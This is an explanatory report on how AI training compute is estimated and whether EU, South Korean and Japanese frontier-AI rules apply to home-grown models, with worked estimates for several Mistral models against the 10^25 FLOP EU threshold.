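# Whether Korean, Japanese and European AI models fall under their own countries' frontier AI rules

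## Training compute and how outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP here means a total count, not a rate per second. The European Union and South Korea place extra safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, and both use training compute as the main test. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the EU and 10^26 in South Korea. Japan's AI law has no compute threshold. Whether a European or South Korean model falls under its home frontier rules therefore depends largely on its training compute, which developers seldom publish and outsiders have to estimate.

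A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed it text split into tokens, which are often parts of words, and the model predicts each next token. The training software then works out how each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly. This stage, called pre-training, usually takes most of the compute. Shorter stages, called post-training, then teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes further compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

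*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, sets out the practical reasons lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure. A developer can work out the compute while planning a training run, before there is a model to test. A cloud provider or regulator can roughly check the figure without seeing proprietary code. Compute is expensive, so a compute threshold applies to well-funded firms and spares small ones. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Across 231 language models in data from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI development, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better.

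Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, though. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs and gets powerful capabilities with a fraction of the FLOP. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because later training stages and inference now matter more than they did. Erben and colleagues concede that the correlation has weakened, but they judge the other available metrics worse for a decision that has to be made before release. The EU and South Korea both use training compute as the proxy in their rules.

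### Two ways to reach the number

One method starts from the model's design. To process a token, the computer runs the model forward to get a prediction, which costs about two FLOP per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). Working backwards to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters active for each token, and D the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the EU line. The formula ignores the extra computation needed to relate distant tokens in long texts, but this is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues put the simple estimate at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed one at 4.06 × 10^25.

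The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × sustained speed per chip × seconds

The sustained speed is the manufacturer's peak speed multiplied by utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the same invented developer used 5,000 chips for three million seconds (about 35 days), each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent utilisation. The compute is again 5,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3 × 10^6 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

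The two methods agree here because the example's numbers were chosen to match. In practice, utilisation is the main weakness, since hardly anyone reports it. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its own method, large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent. That range would put the invented example between 4.5 × 10^24 and 7.5 × 10^24. An outsider who ignored utilisation and multiplied by the peak speed would get 1.5 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model over the EU threshold.

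Developers can estimate their own training compute more easily than outsiders can. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) let them use either method, provided that the result is accurate to within 30 percent in their best judgement. Outsiders can also get fairly close when the inputs for both methods are public. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch AI treats Meta's Llama 2-70B as one of the best-documented models, and estimates its training compute at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from the design.

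### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into blocks, called "experts", and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The parameters in the other blocks are not used in the computation for that token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. Some developers put both counts in the model's name. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active.

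Headlines usually give a model's total parameter count, which can be badly misleading. Compare the invented dense model above with an invented mixture-of-experts model that has 500 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, and is trained on the same 10 trillion tokens. The second model has five times as many parameters but took a fifth of the compute, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting its total parameter count into the formula would give 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the EU line and 25 times the correct figure. The Commission's guidelines give the six-times formula, with the total count, only for dense models. For other designs, their method is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which amounts to using the active count. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn consider this a flaw in the metric, because the mixture-of-experts design lowers the FLOP count without lowering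 capability to match.

Parameter count can also be a poor guide to the training compute of dense models, because compute depends just as much on the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) includes a table that puts a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly eight times the figure for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens.

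### Where the estimates go wrong

Most often the token count is missing, though how often depends on the kind of developer. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families whose parameters anyone can download. Developers gave the size of the training data for 37 of the 41 releases, but only two releases met the audit's standard for reporting the compute of the final run, and only two met it for the length of development. Some others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but with too little detail to qualify. Disclosure does not reliably improve from one release to the next. In 24 such comparisons, the later release scored lower 11 times and higher six times. The sample excludes closed models, so it covers only the more open end of the industry.

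When the token count is missing, estimators tend to use one from an earlier model. *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, assumes in its compute chart that Qwen3.5 was trained on the 36 trillion tokens that its developer reported for Qwen3, and marks larger counts as possible. That is a reasonable guess, but compute is proportional to the token count, so if the true count is twice as high, the true compute is too.

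Reinforcement learning adds compute that the formula misses when D covers only pre-training. The model writes answers, software scores them, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. Each token takes more than six FLOP per parameter because the model has to generate the text before it can learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two FLOP per parameter for generating each token, six for the update and, in some set-ups, two more for a comparison against a reference copy of the model, for a total of eight to ten. Training the invented dense model on one trillion such tokens at the higher rate would add 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of its pre-training compute.

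Few outsiders know how large the reinforcement learning stage is. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 percent of the budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, and say they would have expected less a year earlier. Epoch AI still describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin. The hardware method is also hard to apply because chips run far less efficiently in this stage. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5 to 20 percent utilisation in their main text but only 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, which suggests how uncertain the figure is.

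Synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote for use in training, is even harder for outsiders to see. Erben and colleagues favored leaving most of it out of the compute count because the same data can serve many models, though they noted that the AI Act's recitals list it. The Commission's guidelines include it unless the data are publicly accessible. They also include discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter of the model that writes it. If a model with 200 billion active parameters wrote five trillion tokens for the invented developer, that would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP. With reinforcement learning also included, the invented model's total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, compared with 6 × 10^24 from the simple formula. An estimate from pre-training tokens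 alone omits both synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so it is likely to be low.

Estimates based on a company's chips or budget can overstate a model's training compute because developers also spend heavily on experiments and on models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese firm Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, since experiments use chips less efficiently. Even so, a cluster's full capacity over a year is a poor guide to the compute used for any single model. The Commission's guidelines exclude failed experiments from the compute count when only what the staff learned carries over.

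The last source of error is the number format. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the length typically doubles the speed. A hardware estimate can therefore be off by a factor of two if the outsider assumes 16-bit arithmetic and the developer used 8-bit. The design method is unaffected because the Commission and Epoch AI count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

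### How Epoch AI builds and grades its estimates

Many of the published figures for individual models come from Epoch AI, whose database covers 3,731 models. It lists training compute for 38 percent of them, the number of chips for 23 percent and chip utilisation for 2 percent. Epoch AI uses the developer's compute figure if one has been published. Otherwise it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's design, using active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. If the design details are missing, it estimates compute from the hardware used.

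If neither works, it can estimate compute from benchmark scores. Its researchers use models whose compute they know to fit a curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks. They then read off the compute that would match the unknown model's scores. This assumes that the unknown model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the others did. A developer with unusually good data, or one that distilled a stronger model, would appear to have used more compute than it did.

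Epoch AI also counts the pre-training of any base model towards the total, and records fine-tuning in a separate column. This matters for derived models, which a developer makes by further training, merging or modifying someone else's model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model made from Qwen3.5-397B with a final training run of about three weeks. The original developer probably used nearly all of the compute behind such a model.

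Each entry carries a grade, which reflects the least certain of its compute, parameter and data figures. Epoch AI defines the grades as 90 percent confidence intervals:

| Grade | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | Inputs reported, or only utilisation assumed |
| Likely | 10 times | A further ambiguity, such as an unknown number format |
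| Speculative | 31 times | Chips and training time are themselves guesses |

A "Confident" estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with anything from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25, so it does not show whether the model is over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The whole range is on one side of the threshold only if the estimate is below about 3.3 × 10^24 or above 3 × 10^25.

Each compute figure in the following sections is labeled "disclosed", "calculated" or "bounded by assumption". A disclosed figure is a total that the developer published. A calculated figure comes from one of the two formulas, using inputs that the developer disclosed and that are shown beside it. A figure bounded by assumption uses a stated guess, usually a generous one, for a missing input. Third-party estimates, including Epoch AI's, are labeled according to their inputs.

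A bound on training compute is often enough to judge whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. A model with 30 billion active parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, about one and a half times the 36 trillion reported for Qwen3. Pre-training alone is therefore unlikely to have put such a model over the threshold, even if its developer has never published a token count.

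## What makes a model a regulated frontier model in the EU, South Korea and Japan

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a regulated frontier model, but the developer can contest this, and the regulator can also designate models below that threshold. In South Korea, a system must reach 10^26 FLOP and meet two further conditions before the safety duties apply. Japan has no threshold and relies on voluntary guidelines.

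### The EU presumption

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for developers of all general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform many different tasks. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under the 2025 guidelines of the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The frontier threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, so a European developer whose general-purpose models all stay below it has only the basic duties.

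The frontier duties apply to a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The exemptions for open-source models do not apply to this category. The European Commission's July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists the harms concerned, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

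According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may add benchmarks or change the threshold through secondary legislation called a delegated act. Unless it does so, the guidelines treat compute as the only thing that obliges a developer to notify the Commission.

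Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking its compute in case the total rises. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it was calculated.

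The public may never see a model's compute total. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but it also protects trade secrets and does not require the list to include that figure.

### How a developer can contest the presumption

A developer whose model is over the threshold can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and under the European Commission's guidelines its arguments must manifestly call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The most direct way to do this is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The guidelines also advise developers to describe the model's design, data and training methods. A developer cannot rely on filters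 or other safeguards to exempt its model, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the developer then has to manage.

Rebuttals may succeed more often than the word "exceptionally" suggests, because a model is compared with the most advanced models. Those models keep improving, while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. According to the guidelines, the standard for high-impact capabilities will rise over time. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that is far behind the most advanced models has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023, when hardly any model had used that much compute. Rebuttal is therefore most useful to developers whose models have only just exceeded the threshold.

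Filing arguments does not suspend the duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission then rejects them, the model has belonged to the category since it first met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much stronger.

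### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP into the systemic-risk category, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Either way, it must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. The first are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Where the compute is unknown, the Commission can look at the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training.

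The remaining criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it has access to and its number of registered users. In an FAQ on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular European model could reach that number with modest compute, but this would satisfy only one criterion, and the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model.

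A model designated in this way comes under the extra duties when the Commission informs its developer. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to give the required notification. In that case the duties apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the developer may face a fine.

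An estimate below 10^25 FLOP therefore means only that the presumption does not apply. The model could still come under the EU's frontier rules later.

### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

The Act's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including every stage of training and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer builds a new model from existing weights (the trained values of the parameters), or merges the weights of several models, the compute used to produce those weights counts too. For example, if a developer used 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train one model and another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to build a larger one from its weights, the new model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold even though neither stage exceeds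 it alone.

The total can also grow after release. The guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The hypothetical dense model in the previous section reached 9 × 10^24 FLOP, including reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. If its developer later used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve its reasoning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would have to notify. An outsider estimating a model's total therefore needs to add any training the developer has done since the original release. A separate rule applies when another company modifies the model.

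Developers may leave out compute used to test the model, to train auxiliary models that score its answers during reinforcement learning, and to repeat calculations to save memory. They may also leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, which can be a large exclusion. For example, a parent model with 200 billion active parameters might take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Using it to generate five trillion tokens of private training text would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training a smaller model on that text might take another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a model at four times the threshold. The Commission could bring the smaller model into the category only by designating it.

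All of this is the Commission's reading of the Act, set out in guidelines that do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts differently has to be ready to defend its method.

### EU dates and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and models that first reached the EU market after that date must comply from the start. Developers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. Under the guidelines, this later deadline covers a model's entire lifecycle, including updates. Companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before 2 August 2025 are to receive particular consideration under the guidelines, which would include any European developer crossing the threshold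 for the first time.

For the first year, the Commission had no power to punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with developers as the preferred first step and the formal powers as a fallback. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties.

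Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as employment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also bans some further uses of AI and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

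The Omnibus did not change the test for systemic risk. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such labels. The deadline for older general-purpose models is still 2 August 2027. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page keeps that date but has new ones for high-risk systems and for labeling AI-generated content.

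### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. It merged 19 bills, according to an OECD database entry, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A law firm's overview, Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), divides the AI covered by the act's duties into high-impact, generative and high-performance AI.

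Only the high-performance AI category depends on compute. A system is high-impact if its use can greatly affect people's lives or basic rights in fields such as medicine, energy or transport. *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026), a report by the Newsis news agency, explains that operators of high-impact systems need a risk management plan and human oversight. Operators of generative AI must disclose that their content comes from AI, so the operator of a Korean chatbot has legal duties whatever the chatbot's size.

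The frontier rule is Article 32, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, KLRI (2026), titles "Obligation to ensure artificial intelligence safety". The article itself refers only to cumulative training compute and leaves the level to a presidential decree. Presidential Decree No. 36053 set the level and added two more conditions. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a report for the technology news site ZDNet Korea, gives all three:

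- The cumulative compute used for training is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- The system uses the most advanced AI technology.
- There is concern that the system could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

A system must meet all of South Korea's conditions to fall under Article 32, so compute alone is not enough. A system trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could still fall outside the article because newer technology had overtaken it, or because its likely effects were too limited. Neither of these two conditions has a numerical threshold, which leaves the developer and the government a lot of room to disagree. In the EU, a model over the compute threshold is in the category unless its developer successfully argues that it should be excluded.

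South Korea's compute condition alone is hard to meet. A dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens. To reach the Korean threshold, it would need about 167 trillion, more than four times the 36 trillion reported for Qwen3. Because all three conditions are necessary, the government cannot apply Article 32 to a system at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable or widely used it is, without first changing the decree. South Korea has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate models below the threshold.

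A company whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development and operation. It must set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Companies must judge for themselves, at least initially, whether their systems meet the conditions. The Act has an article on confirming whether a system is high-impact AI, but none for high-performance AI.

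### Where the Korean number came from

The draft decree that the Science Ministry released in September 2025 already contained the 10^26 figure, and the consultation did not change it. The ministry held the formal consultation from 12 November to 22 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, a day before it took effect.

Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a later amendment to the decree that widens the groups entitled to help with access to AI and sets up a system for identifying AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying. The amendment was due to take effect on 21 July 2026. Both news reports, from September and November 2026, still give the threshold as 10^26 FLOP.

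South Korea's compute threshold has a precedent in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in its frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, the month of the Korean draft. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. South Korea has no revenue test and narrows its rule through conditions about technology and risk.

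South Korea's enforcement is much milder than the EU's. The maximum administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. If a company fails to meet the Article 32 duties, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The government has also promised not to impose fines during a grace period of at least a year, which runs until late January 2027 at the earliest.

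### Japan's law without a threshold

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It does not classify AI models by compute, capability or risk, so it has no category for frontier models. Most of its provisions are instructions to the government. They create an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the cabinet and led by the prime minister, and call for a national AI plan and support for research, computing facilities and training.

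Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. The government can study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice to the companies involved. These provisions apply regardless of a model's size. Japan's enforceable limits on AI come from general laws, such as those on copyright and personal data.

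The Act also requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, which it did in December 2025. These set out general principles such as safety, fairness and transparency. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, contain more detailed requests to frontier developers. Those business guidelines have a separate part on advanced AI systems, based on the Hiroshima AI Process, an international agreement that Japan led as G7 chair in 2023.

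Developers of advanced systems should, under these guidelines:

- identify and reduce risks before release and throughout the system's life, including through red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave
- look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release
- publish the system's capabilities and limitations
- share information about risks and incidents with governments and other developers
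- protect the model's weights against theft
- where feasible, mark AI-generated content so that users can recognise it.

Many of the measures in the Hiroshima documents resemble what the EU requires of developers of systemic-risk models, but a Japanese developer can decline them without breaking the law. The documents describe advanced systems as the most advanced foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and generative AI systems, without setting a numerical threshold. Each developer decides whether its own model fits that description. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024, publishes guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming, but it cannot compel a developer to submit a model for testing.

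### The three tests side by side

| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | At least 10^26 FLOP, most advanced technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects, all together | None in law; voluntary guidelines refer to "advanced AI systems" |
| Who decides | The developer notifies; the Commission rules on objections and can designate models itself | The company assesses its own system; the Science Ministry can investigate and order corrections | Each developer, for the purposes of the guidelines |
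| Can the developer rebut it? | Yes, by showing that the model poses no systemic risk; the duties continue in the meantime | There is no presumption to rebut, but the company can argue that one of the conditions is not met | There is nothing to rebut |
| Can the rules reach a model below the line? | Yes, if the Commission designates it under the Annex XIII criteria | Not under Article 32; the duties for high-impact and generative AI may still apply | There is no line; the general duty to cooperate applies at any size |

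## Mistral and the EU presumption of systemic risk

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the EU developer most likely to have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes passed this threshold. The edition that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models, two of them from Mistral and none from any other EU developer. Mistral does not appear to have published a compute total for any of its large models, so every estimate relies on at least one guess. Mistral Large 2 (2024) and Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) are probably above the threshold. Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) is probably below it, and Medium 3.5 (2026) could be on either side.

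### Mistral Large 2

Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, so training it took about 7.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token (six times 123 billion). At that rate, it would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 13.6 trillion training tokens. Mistral did not say how many tokens it used.

Epoch AI puts Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold (bounded by assumption). It combined what it knew about the previous model, Mistral Large, with details of the training cluster and an estimate from benchmark scores. Its figure for Mistral Large is 1.1 × 10^25 (also bounded by assumption), which it calculated from the known training cost using the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company. If Mistral paid less than Scaleway's price, the same money bought more compute. The estimate for Mistral Large is only 10 percent over the threshold, which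 is far too small a margin to show whether the model crossed it.

The benchmark part of the Large 2 estimate is uncertain too. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, hiding each figure and estimating it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. If the Large 2 estimate were too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure would be 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch AI marks both Mistral estimates "low-precision".

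Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 28 trillion training tokens for Large 2, which was a lot for 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released the same month, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming Large 2 was trained on the same number of tokens, it would have taken 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP before any post-training. That is still above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but much closer to it than Epoch AI's estimate.

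### Mistral Large 3

Large 3 is a mixture-of-experts model that, according to Mistral, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. Training it therefore took about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a third of what Large 2 needed, although Large 3 is more than five times as big. It would cross the EU threshold at about 41 trillion training tokens.

The token count is missing for Mistral Large 3 as well. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page records no information on the pre-training or fine-tuning data. If Mistral used 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, the pre-training compute would be 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model the size of Large 2 also wrote five trillion tokens of private training text for Large 3, that would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, just above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Mistral does use its own models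 to write training data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 3B, a much smaller model released on the same day as Large 3, lists Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3 among the models used to generate synthetic data.

Mistral did disclose its hardware, which allows a second estimate. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, which Nvidia rates at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation the whole cluster performs about 10^23 FLOP a day:

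3,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10^23

At that rate, training would take 97 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Mistral did not say how long the run lasted. If we assume 60 days, it would have used 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and if we assume 120 days, 1.2 × 10^25.

Mistral may have trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' peak speed, but the practical gain is smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit, on chips with the same peak speed as the H200. V3 is similar in design to Mistral's model and has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, which implies 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, only 35 percent of the 16-bit peak. At that speed, a cluster of 3,000 chips would need almost four months to reach the EU threshold.

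Large 3 is therefore over the threshold only if Mistral trained it on the full cluster for more than three months, or if post-training and synthetic data added a lot of compute to a shorter run. Neither is impossible, but it seems more likely that the model is under the threshold.

### Medium 3.5 and the small models

Much less is known about Medium 3.5. A web article, foxxelabs' *Mistral AI's Medium 3.5*, gives its size as 128 billion parameters but doesn't make clear whether the model is dense, which greatly affects the estimate. A dense model of this size would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 13 trillion training tokens. It would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 (15.6 trillion), and 2.8 × 10^25 if trained on as many as Qwen3 (36 trillion). Both token counts are assumptions. A mixture-of-experts model with a fifth of its parameters active would stay below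 the threshold even with 36 trillion tokens, at 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

So despite its name, a dense Medium 3.5 would be more likely than Large 3 to exceed the threshold. Mistral may also have built it from the weights of Medium 3, in which case the compute used to train Medium 3 would count too. The December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave Medium 3 zero for training compute, length of training, hardware and data size. Without this information, nobody outside Mistral can use either formula to estimate Medium 3's compute.

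The small models that Mistral released alongside Large 3 are easy to rule out. The largest has 14 billion parameters and would need to be trained on about 119 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral launched Large 4 as a public preview on 6 October 2026. It has 49 billion active parameters and, according to Mistral's documentation, 1.05 trillion in total. Under the design formula, its training compute would cross the EU threshold at 34 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Qwen3 was trained on. No token count for Large 4 seems to be public, but more is known about its hardware than for any earlier Mistral model.

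Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, a report for the technology news site VentureBeat, rounds the number to 4,000 and adds that the training took "roughly two months". Each of these chips has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, two and a half times that of an H200. Over 60 days, 3,800 of them could perform at most 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The share of this that went into the model depends on utilisation:

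| Utilisation (16-bit peak) | Training compute, bounded by assumption | Tokens this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 34 trillion |
| 30 percent | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 50 trillion |
| 40 percent | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 67 trillion |
| 50 percent | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 84 trillion |

Large 4's estimated training compute exceeds the EU threshold if average chip utilization was between 30 and 50 percent, the range Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. The estimate falls below the threshold only if utilization averaged about 20 percent or less. Using 8-bit arithmetic would raise the estimate.

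The token column calls for some caution, because at 40 percent utilisation Mistral would have trained on 67 trillion tokens, almost twice the 36 trillion Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Mistral may have used that many, since it trained Large 4 on images as well as text in more than 160 languages, and developers can train on the same data more than once. Alternatively, the two months may have included interruptions and slower stages such as reinforcement learning. If Mistral used 36 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.06 × 10^25 (bounded by assumption), just over the threshold. A figure between 1 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 fits both methods best.

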